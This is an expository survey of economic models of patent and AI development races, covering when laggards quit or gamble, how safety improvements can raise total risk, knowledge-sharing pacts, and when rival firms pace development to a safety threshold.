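In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked how large a head start a firm needs before its rival stops competing. In their simplest race, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. One firm working alone would expect a profit, but if two firms kept going until the discovery, each would expect a loss. In this race, even a one-day head start is enough to make the rival stop competing.

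The argument works backwards from late in the race. As the firms gain experience, a discovery becomes more likely and carrying on becomes more attractive. The firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where it would break even against an active rival. From then on it is sure to stay, so the rival, which would still expect a loss, has to quit. The rival can foresee that holding on won't drive the leader out, so it leaves at the start.

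This is the most extreme form of the discouragement effect, because the laggard may drop out even when its chance of winning is nearly as good as the leader's. It could still make the discovery first by luck, but it can never overtake the leader in experience while the leader keeps working, so it can never become the favourite.

The result changes if the laggard can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, so that a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patent. A laggard that makes the preliminary invention first becomes the favourite, and the former leader may then drop out. That possibility can keep the laggard in the race for some time, even though both firms would expect a loss if neither ever quit.

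A laggard can also overtake if the leader is slow to notice the laggard's effort. In another version of the race, progress is certain, but each firm sees its rival's effort one period late. A firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

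The laggard would sprint and tie if it knew the leader would take one step, and would quit if it knew the leader would sprint. But if the laggard were sure to quit, the leader would have no need to sprint. Both therefore have to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the leader takes the single step 60% of the time and the laggard quits 60% of the time. The laggard wins about one race in eight, and its expected profit is zero.

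If one firm leads by two steps or more, the laggard quits at once and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both choose the faster pace. As the delay before each firm sees its rival's effort shrinks, the laggard's chance of surprising the leader disappears, and even a tiny lead is again enough to make the laggard quit.

A bigger prize can make the laggard more likely to quit. If the prize doubles to 20, the leader sprints 70% of the time instead of 40%, and the laggard quits 80% of the time instead of 60%. Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger reward raises the laggard's expected effort, but by their own formula it lowers that effort wherever the laggard was already competing. A larger prize does make a laggard that is one step behind willing to compete from further away from the finish.

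Other patent-race models give less abrupt results. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the laggard and that both make more as the gap closes. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found the same in a two-stage race. Liu and colleagues' results for patient firms are similar.

If faster development is less safe, a laggard that gives up makes the race safer, because the leader can then slow down. But the laggard quits only if the race can't support two firms, and a company that earns good money in second place doesn't have that reason to leave. The laggard in these models can also choose only how much to spend. If it could choose a riskier kind of research, it might stay.

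*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds the choice of a risky move. A laggard that isn't far behind stays in the race because the move might let it catch up. As the move's outcome becomes less variable, the model returns to the 1983 result, in which a slight lead is enough to make the laggard quit.

### Why a laggard prefers the gamble

Suppose a firm is three steps behind with one round left. It can take one sure step, or it can gamble on a project that has a one-in-four chance of gaining four steps and otherwise gains none. Both options gain one step on average. The leader has the same two options. Whoever is ahead after the round wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

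The sure step doesn't help the laggard, which would still finish behind. If the leader takes its own sure step, the lead grows to four steps, and a successful gamble brings the laggard level. The laggard then wins half the time, so its overall chance is 12.5%. The leader does best by taking the sure step. If it gambled too, its project would fail three times out of four, leaving the lead at three steps, and the laggard could overtake it by gaining four. The laggard's overall chance would rise to almost 19%.

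The same calculation for other leads gives these results:

| Lead before the last round | Leader | Laggard | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sure step | sure step | 50% |
| 1 | gambles 57% of the time | gambles 86% of the time | 21% |
| 2 | gambles | gambles | 19% |
| 3 | sure step | gambles | 12.5% |
| 4 or more | sure step | cannot win | 0% |

In the row for a lead of two, the leader gambles. A sure step would extend its lead to three, but a successful gamble by the laggard would still overturn that. If the leader gambles too, it loses only when its own project fails and the laggard's succeeds. So a leader takes the sure step only when its lead is long enough for that step to be a good defence against the laggard's gamble.

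Economists have proved more general versions of this pattern. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard the risky one, in a race with no fixed end. In Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, both players can affect how much the lead fluctuates but not its average direction. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant. A version of this work appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics* as *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2007).

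The level firms in the table don't gamble, because with one round left a sure step beats a rival's gamble three times out of four. Whether close rivals take risks therefore depends on the gambles available and the time remaining. The time remaining also affects when a laggard needs to gamble. With two rounds left and a steady leader, a laggard three steps behind loses nothing by taking a sure step first and gambling in the last round.

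The laggard would accept much worse odds than one in four. It prefers even a 5% chance of four steps to a sure step, although that gamble gains only a fifth of a step on average. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a laggard can choose a worse line of research for a related reason. Suppose one approach has a 50% chance of working and another has a 30% chance. If both firms use the better approach and it succeeds or fails for both together, the laggard never gains ground. If the laggard switches to the other approach, there is a 15% chance that its approach works and the leader's fails. The laggard gives up average progress for a chance of catching up, so the leader usually pulls further away.

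A laggard may stop gambling if it has something to lose. In the example, suppose a laggard keeps a business worth a fraction b of the prize if it finishes no more than three steps behind. Against a steady leader, a sure step is worth b because it preserves the business. A gamble is worth 0.125 + 0.25b, because a failed project leaves the laggard four steps behind and out of business. The laggard therefore gambles only if b is below one sixth. By this reasoning, a company with good revenue from its second-best product is less likely to gamble than one whose funding depends on catching up.

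None of these gambles involves a disaster. A laggard that skips safety tests has something to lose if it would suffer in a disaster and would rather lose the race than cause one.

### A laggard that can deploy too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a laggard whose gamble may cause a disaster for both sides. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology successfully, which would give the winner a lasting strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level.

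In every period, a state also chooses whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how capable a version to use, up to its own knowledge level. Full deployment means using the most capable version it can, and partial deployment means using a version one level lower, which it understands better. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy fully, deploy partially or wait, while a state at level 1 can only deploy fully or wait.

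Each attempt ends in victory, disaster or neither. The chance of disaster is δ₀ (the "full implementation risk") for full deployment and a smaller δ₁ for partial deployment. More capable versions are more likely to win. The state with the more capable version goes first, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt ends in neither victory nor disaster. If the versions are equally capable, chance decides who goes first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it wins without risk.

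Both states value a win at 0, a loss at −e and a disaster at −1. These are the payoffs of the 2013 model, shifted by one unit. Enmity e is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The laggard in the 2013 race was harmless because it never won, but in this model its attempt can cause a disaster even if it has little chance of winning.

A strategy specifies what a state does when it leads by 2 to 1, when it lags by 1 to 2 and when the two are tied at level 2. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy. When there are several such equilibria, they study the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

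### How safer technology can raise the total risk

One of the paper's charts shows a race that starts with one state ahead and with enmity at 0.3. Partial deployment has a 5% chance of disaster. Each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more, a level-1 version does nothing half the time, and a level-2 version does nothing 5% of the time. The chart varies only the full implementation risk, and the safest equilibrium changes at about 17% and again at about 20%. Solving the model with these settings gives the total risks in the last column:

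| Full implementation risk | Leader | Laggard | Tied states | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | full deployment | full deployment | full deployment | 6% |
| 16% | full deployment | full deployment | full deployment | 17% |
| 18% | partial deployment | waits | full deployment | 9% |
| 22% | waits | waits | partial deployment | 4% |

If engineers reduced the full implementation risk from 22% to 16%, each full deployment would be safer, but the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from 4% to 17%. The states would start using versions that had previously been too dangerous. Even a reduction to 6% would leave the race slightly riskier than it was at 22%. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

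The reason for the leader's change at about 20% is less obvious, since the partial deployment it gives up is as safe as before. The leader stops because it now expects tied states to deploy only partially. This makes the outcome less bad for the leader if its rival catches up, so it can wait and perhaps reach level 3, where there is no risk.

These numbers depend on the equilibrium. At a full implementation risk of 22%, the model also has an equilibrium in which tied states deploy fully because each expects the other to. In that equilibrium, the leader deploys partially instead of waiting, and the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 4%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to take risks is moderate, because states then hold back only if they trust their rival to do the same.

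Higher enmity raises the peak in total risk and moves it to the right. With enmity at 0.6, a deployment has to be more dangerous before a state will refuse it. Very hostile states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, so safety research on those versions simply reduces the danger. Between less hostile states, a small improvement in safety could lead a cautious state to deploy a version it would otherwise have refused. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore suggests that researchers sometimes hold back an improvement until it is large, or work on the safety of a less powerful version that states could use instead.

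This advice assumes that states know the risks accurately and respond to small changes in them, and that there are a few separate versions with sharp jumps between them. The improvement would help if a state underestimated the danger and deployed at 22% anyway, or if states couldn't tell that anyone had made the improvement.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Let b be the chance that an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. The paper calls it low-tech performance, and it measures how capable the laggard is. When partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment has an intermediate risk and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough, the comparison depends on b multiplied by enmity:

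- If be is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before level 3, and there is no risk in a gap or a tie.
- If be is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If be is above τ, a gap is riskier than a tie.

The limit of 2δ₁ comes from comparing waiting with partial deployment. If two tied states both wait, each loses half the time, for an expected loss of e/2. A partial deployment at the laggard's level of capability ends the race with probability b, which reduces the expected loss by be/2, but it adds a disaster risk of δ₁. Deployment is therefore worthwhile if be/2 is greater than δ₁, or equivalently if be is greater than 2δ₁.

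A laggard expects to lose most of the time, so its expected loss is closer to e than to e/2. However, its only option is full deployment, which carries the higher risk δ₀. An attempt is worthwhile roughly when b × e is greater than δ₀. The product is too small if the laggard is weak (low b) or only moderately hostile (low e), so only a laggard that is both capable and very hostile takes the risk.

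The settings of another chart in the paper show how much this can matter. Full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster and partial deployment 1%, a level-2 version ends the race 25% of the time, and each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. Setting b at 14% and solving for three levels of enmity gives:

| Enmity | Does the laggard deploy? | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk when tied |
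|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | no | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.85 | yes | 41% | 7% |

The laggard starts to deploy when enmity reaches about 0.8. Each of its repeated attempts then carries an 11% risk, compared with 1% for each attempt by tied states. At the middle level of enmity, a gap is barely safer than a tie, because the leader deploys partially in both cases. A gap can reduce risk more when knowledge grows faster. In the chart with enmity at 0.3 and a full implementation risk of 22%, the disaster risk is 4% with a gap and 9% in a tie.

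A laggard that catches up with the leader has also learned how to make its version safer, so the comparison reflects more than how close the rivals are. Slowing the leader down to the laggard's level would not bring the same benefit, because two states tied at level 1 would have no partial deployment to fall back on. The pattern is therefore a stronger argument for helping a desperate laggard to better understand the technology than for simply narrowing the gap.

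### How a laggard can push the leader into risk

When a disaster would hurt both states, a leader has to worry about both losing and the laggard's next attempt. In the earlier chart with enmity at 0.3, at a full implementation risk of 16%, the leader prefers partial deployment, the safer version, if the laggard waits. Partial deployment is then worth −0.11 to the leader, compared with −0.17 for full deployment.

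If the laggard deploys, the leader switches from preferring partial deployment to preferring full deployment. The leader's payoff from partial deployment falls to −0.27. Its partial version is only as capable as the laggard's, so half the time the laggard goes first, with a 16% chance of disaster and a 34% chance of winning. The payoff from full deployment barely changes, at −0.18, because the leader always goes first and its attempt nearly always ends the race. The leader therefore accepts a 16% risk of causing a disaster itself, instead of 5%.

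Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it fears what its enemy will do later. The rule that the more capable version goes first probably makes the effect stronger than it would be in reality. They expect a similar incentive without the rule, though, because winning would still prevent later attempts by the laggard.

The paper's main findings still hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader then has no safety reason to forestall the laggard, but enmity still gives both states a reason to take risks. With three states, having two leaders and one laggard can be safest when enmity and capability are intermediate. If even level 3 carries some risk, a large gap is still the most dangerous position when the laggard is hostile and capable, and the safest when it is not.

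A more important limit is the model's assumption that research costs nothing and progresses at a fixed rate. A state that is far behind in this model keeps learning while it waits, whereas a laggard in a patent race quits to save money. Success also depends on a state's own version, so a state that is far behind in knowledge may still win outright. A race that ends once one side is too far behind would work differently, and the authors expect the most corner-cutting just before that point.

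### Paying the laggard to hold back

A government could try to make a race with a frustrated laggard safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mentions both options but says that reducing enmity may work better. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge, the laggard stops its own research, and the gap between them stays the same. Grossman and Shapiro had earlier studied whether the leader in a patent race would license its results to the laggard.

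In Stafford and Trager's model, two states accumulate discoveries about AI, and any new discovery might be transformative AI, which gives the state that reaches it first a permanent advantage. Each period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. The leader gets the full benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of a discovery they share.

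Under the pact, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Accidents are rarer because only one state is experimenting. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and both states race. A Markov perfect equilibrium would rule out such a threat.

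Stafford and Trager give a numerical case with high stakes. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period and has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The pact works at only one gap:

| Gap in discoveries | Would the leader keep the pact? | Would the laggard keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 or more | no | yes |

A rival one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up. A leader three discoveries ahead is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries. Each one it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period from then on.

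If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share in order to avoid one. Higher stakes can make cooperation possible because they make the leader willing to share at gaps where the laggard is willing to hold back.

When everyday discoveries bring little benefit, a long enough lead always prevents a race. A distant laggard either accepts the pact or stops research without one, as in the patent races. If discoveries are somewhat more valuable, a long lead can still prevent a race when accidents are costly, because the leader then shares to stop the laggard from experimenting. If discoveries are valuable enough, no lead prevents a race.

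Paying the laggard to pause its research is sometimes less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. The gap grows during the pause, and the laggard may eventually fall too far behind to compete, which leaves the leader no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this would restart its research before then, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning neither would keep to the agreement even at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to punish a broken promise. This advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In some other cases, only payments work.

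The pact can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but under some settings it still prefers not to, because the research costs money and an accident would reveal it. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something at regular intervals. That arrangement may break down through bad luck, since the laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing new for a long time from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, so their results don't show that a pact would survive both at once.

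Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose final text the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. In the model's terms, these countries were close enough to the leaders to be worth bargaining with, but not so close that they refused the deal.

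The example is suggestive at best. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint, and alliances with nuclear powers gave many countries another reason not to build weapons. Some studies also find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. An AI pact could have the same problem if the shared discoveries made it easier for a rival that was behind to resume the race.

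In Stafford and Trager's two models, the laggard most likely to gamble is capable and hostile, and the leader has good reason to bargain with it. But high enmity also makes losing worse for the laggard, so it must be further behind before it will agree. A rival that has almost caught up may refuse a deal however much knowledge the leader offers, and one that is very far behind may get no offer.

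## When a leader slows down to let safety catch up

A leader can slow down and hope that its rival will slow down too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a regulator.

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed, or racing). Development itself costs nothing. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of the institutions that handle AI, rises at a fixed speed g, where g is between 0 and 1. Pacing means keeping the frontier exactly on the threshold by moving at speed g.

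Let D be the frontier's distance above the threshold. There is no danger while D is zero or less. Above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good arrives at a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as D grows. Only the more capable firm's position affects the hazard, so a laggard adds no risk. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

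$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$$

where α is larger than β, so equal progress by both firms raises profits for both.

### Two cutoffs and three regions

Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of r = 3, the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. For each unit of current profit, two level firms on the threshold get the following from pacing forever and from racing forever:

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} = 0.4, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

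Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would cause the same loss in a race from the threshold as the actual hazard, which may start low and rise. At λ = 0.9, racing is worth 0.345.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, both prefer a joint race, and either can start one. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm's own extra speed adds (1 − g)α, or 1, to its profit growth, because the rival's progress is the same either way. The firm slows down alone only if the hazard is above this second cutoff.

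| Effective hazard | In the example | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; none with permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; constant racing is not one |

In the middle region, each firm slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. Suppose λ = 0.9, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows down while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. The leader has gained a short safe period but lost its lead, and its total payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing from the start. If the follower instead slows down after catching up, the leader's total payoff is about 0.370, by Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

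The hazard in this example rises in proportion to distance. A race from the threshold has about an 80% chance of disaster within one unit of time, yet racing pays a firm only 14% less than pacing, because a firm with a discount rate of 3 cares little about profits after that time. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own profits, but they note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace.

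### How the pacing equilibrium works

The follower always races, because its progress raises its profit without adding to the danger and lets both firms slow down together sooner.

The leader races while it is below the threshold. Once above it, the leader chooses how far to race before pausing. It may pause immediately or never. During the pause, the threshold rises at speed g and the follower approaches at speed 1. If the threshold reaches the leader first, the leader moves with it while the follower catches up. If the follower reaches the leader first, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them. Either way, once the leader has paused, the two firms end up level and moving with the threshold, with no further risk.

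Racing a little before pausing can make sense when safety advances quickly. In another of the paper's examples, g is 0.9, so a racing leader moves away from the threshold at a speed of only 0.1. The leader can gain some capability with only a small increase in danger before it waits for its rival.

The leader gives up its entire lead to reach this arrangement, because both firms hold back only when they are tied. In the 2013 race, by contrast, exactly tied rivals take no precautions.

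### Why a larger lead can mean less restraint

While a leader on the threshold paces and the follower races, the leader's profits have a net discount rate of r + β − gα, or 3 in the example. If that phase lasted forever, it would be worth 1/3. Once the follower draws level, pacing together is worth 0.4. A lead of Δ delays that by Δ/(1 − g), so the value of slowing down is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \left(0.4 - \frac{1}{3}\right)e^{-6\Delta}$$

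Racing is worth 0.345 whatever the lead. Both figures are per unit of the leader's current profit.

| Lead Δ | Time until the follower draws level | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The leader slows down if its lead is below about 0.29 and races forever if its lead is longer. It benefits from slowing down because its rival will then show restraint too, but only once the rival has caught up. With a longer lead, catching up takes longer, and the follower's progress reduces the leader's profits in the meantime.

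Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, in this equilibrium, a larger lead never turns a leader that races into one that pauses if its distance above safety stays the same. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however far ahead it is.

This is the opposite of the one-shot result s = Δ/e, where a lead protects the leader from being undercut. Here there is no finish line, and a leader whose rival catches up still earns half of the business on favorable terms. The result also depends on the follower racing until it catches up. If the follower could credibly promise to pace from behind, the leader could slow down without giving up its lead, but the pacing equilibrium includes no such promise.

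### Why a leader far above safety never pauses

During a pause the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, which takes D/g. With the same values and two level firms, the wait looks like this:

| Distance above safety | Length of the wait | Chance of getting through it without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 7% |

Firms that are tied value waiting and racing equally at a distance of about 0.65, and they race at greater distances. Racing makes a disaster even more likely, but it raises profits immediately, while the benefits of a pause come late and only if the firms survive. A firm that is strictly ahead stops pausing at a shorter distance, since it also loses its lead while it waits.

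These firms are therefore least willing to stop when the danger is greatest, so they have to start holding back while the frontier is still close to the threshold. This follows from the assumption that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A firm that is unlikely to earn those profits anyway has little to lose from a disaster.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is 0.4 everywhere above the threshold, racing is the only equilibrium in the example at g = 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria at g = 0.7, and pacing but not racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.9. If the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, because the hazard rises very slowly when the frontier moves only slightly faster than safety.

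### Threats, turns and hidden progress

Outside Markov perfect equilibria, firms can respond to past conduct, so they could agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either speeds up. But with these profits, the threat doesn't widen the range of hazards at which permanent pacing from a tie is possible, because either firm can guarantee itself the value of a joint race and pacing must be worth at least that much.

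Memory also lets firms cooperate in a way that is more profitable for both but less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. The hazard must be constant and lie between the two cutoffs, and the hazard and discount rate must add up to less than α. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 1.1 meet these conditions.

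Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag of L, and that profits and danger also begin at deployment. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival immediately starts racing.

For a constant hazard above the threshold, the paper's formulas give these limits at α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3:

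| Hazard | Largest lead at which a leader on the threshold slows down | Longest lag at which level firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, a firm can ruin the arrangement by racing undetected for a tenth of a unit of time. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm wouldn't want to race ahead of a pacing rival even if nobody could ever detect it.

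Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems. They assume that undeployed models are harmless. If a secret model could already cause a disaster, the firm racing in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from the model. Firms would then be less tempted to race in secret, but any firm that did so would put both at risk sooner.

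### If a stop is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops permanently, and that danger comes only from advancing. In their model, the frontier always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. The paper also proves that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped level with it.

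To see why, suppose both firms have reached that point. If the first firm stops, the second sees this and stops too, because going further against a stationary rival is no longer worth the risk. If the first firm continues, it can do no better than it would against a stationary rival, so continuing isn't worth the risk for it either, and both firms stop. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows how the rest will react.

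The two limits can be far apart. In one example, firms divide a growing market according to their relative technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit of progress. With the paper's values, the frontier ends up between 1.9 and 3.5. The chance of disaster along the way is 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper. If the firms always shared the market equally, both limits would fall to 1.0 and the chance of disaster to 22%.

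A firm that stops permanently cannot punish a rival that carries on. With the exponential profits used above and a hazard that rises as technology advances, both firms would be better off if they stopped together when the hazard reached α − β, but neither stops until the hazard reaches α. In the later model, pacing can last at hazards between these two cutoffs because a firm that has slowed can speed up again. The freedom to restart is therefore useful to firms that can watch each other, even though it seems to weaken a promise to pause.

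Slow detection can remove the upper limit. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1, the discount rate is 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2. Even so, if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though firms may still overshoot because each wants to stop second. Faster detection also reduces what a firm gains by holding out and shrinks the expected overshoot.

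Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. How much a firm trusts its rival now matters as well, and faster detection can do harm. With the same values and an 8% chance that each firm is rational, the effect depends on the average detection time:

- If detection takes longer than about 2.3 units, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.
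- If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.
- If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

Partial transparency can therefore be worse than less transparency, but only when trust is in an intermediate range. The 8% figure is so low because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, and less extreme stakes would require more trust.

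### A lead as time to respond

For a government or firm that might pause, the practical value of a lead is the time it leaves to react if a rival keeps going. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that time for two countries. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Let u be the ratio of this learned progress to its own research at the moment the leader halts. If speeds are otherwise constant, then

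$$\frac{\text{time to catch a halted leader}}{\text{lead in months}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

At u = 4, the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If it copies nothing, the ratio is 1 and it catches up in six months.

The same six-month lead can therefore be worth very different amounts of time. In Gan's full model computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up research. These are the times a follower needs if it secretly breaks a mutual pause:

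| Follower's initial progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After 24 months of pause |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

The capability gap stays the same throughout the pause, but the follower's stock of chips grows, so it could close that gap faster. For the follower in the top row, an inspection system that finds cheating within ten months is fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when that follower needs only 8.6 months to close the gap.

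Shorter catch-up times require more monitoring, which both countries must be willing to pay for. With Gan's invented national payoffs, they can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement even at the start. The shrinking response time is the sounder result, since it requires only that computing power grows and the gap stays frozen. The pause lengths depend on payoffs for which no evidence exists and on the assumption that being overtaken is itself a serious loss. In the main case, a follower that broke the pause on the first day would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would still finish first after its scheduled restart.

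The threat to restart can also fail to deter cheating if racing is too dangerous. If Gan replaces the invented risks with those of his takeoff scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower go ahead than race it. No amount of monitoring would deter cheating until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race safe enough for the leader to carry out its threat. After month 10.4, monitoring would become too expensive.

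### What depends on the assumptions

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that a follower creates no danger of its own, which makes a leader's slowdown look safer than it may be. In Gan's model, the follower has its own hazard and less safety knowledge than the leader. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to work on safety while the follower keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A long slowdown reduces the risk much less. The leader could stay ahead while using only 0.85% of its computing power for capability research, but the risk would be 72% because the follower would draw close at a dangerously high level of capability. Using 2.5% would lower the risk to 57%. A rule that slows the leader whenever its own monthly hazard reaches a ceiling cuts the risk from the leader alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk, including the follower's, to 97%.

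These figures are also based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI for defence. For a mutual pause of 24 months, the risk is 7% under that assumption but 79% if the follower's programme continues to the end, so a leader's restraint does little good if it cannot affect what the follower does afterwards.

The two-firm assumption seems to matter less for the cutoffs than for whether an agreement holds. Suppose each of n − 1 rivals lowers a firm's profit at rate β. Comparing joint pacing with joint racing then gives a lower cutoff of (1 − g)[α − (n − 1)β], while the upper cutoff stays at (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and g = 0.5, adding a third firm reduces the lower cutoff from 0.75 to 0.5. This extension, which is not in the paper, suggests that firms have more to gain from pacing together when there are more of them,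 but all of them have to take part, and each additional firm is another that might race in secret.

The results also depend on the assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed. If a pause freed staff and computing power for safety and raised g from 0.5 to 0.75 while it lasted, the wait from a distance of 0.3 would shrink from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of surviving it would rise from 56% to 68%. But safety researchers may need new models to study. If the threshold stopped rising whenever the frontier did, pausing above it would never end the danger. At a constant hazard of 0.9, an endless pause would be worth 0.26 to level firms, compared with 0.34 for racing. Firms that could choose their safety spending would also be tempted to leave it to their rivals, because a higher threshold protects everyone.

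Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that firms agree on the hazard. This still allows for some ignorance, since the hazard in *Racing to Ruin* can represent a disaster that strikes at an unknown level of technology, as long as both firms assign the same probabilities to each level. Disagreement is more damaging. In the first example, if one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9, the first firm prefers racing to pacing. The second, knowing its rival will race, does better by racing too.

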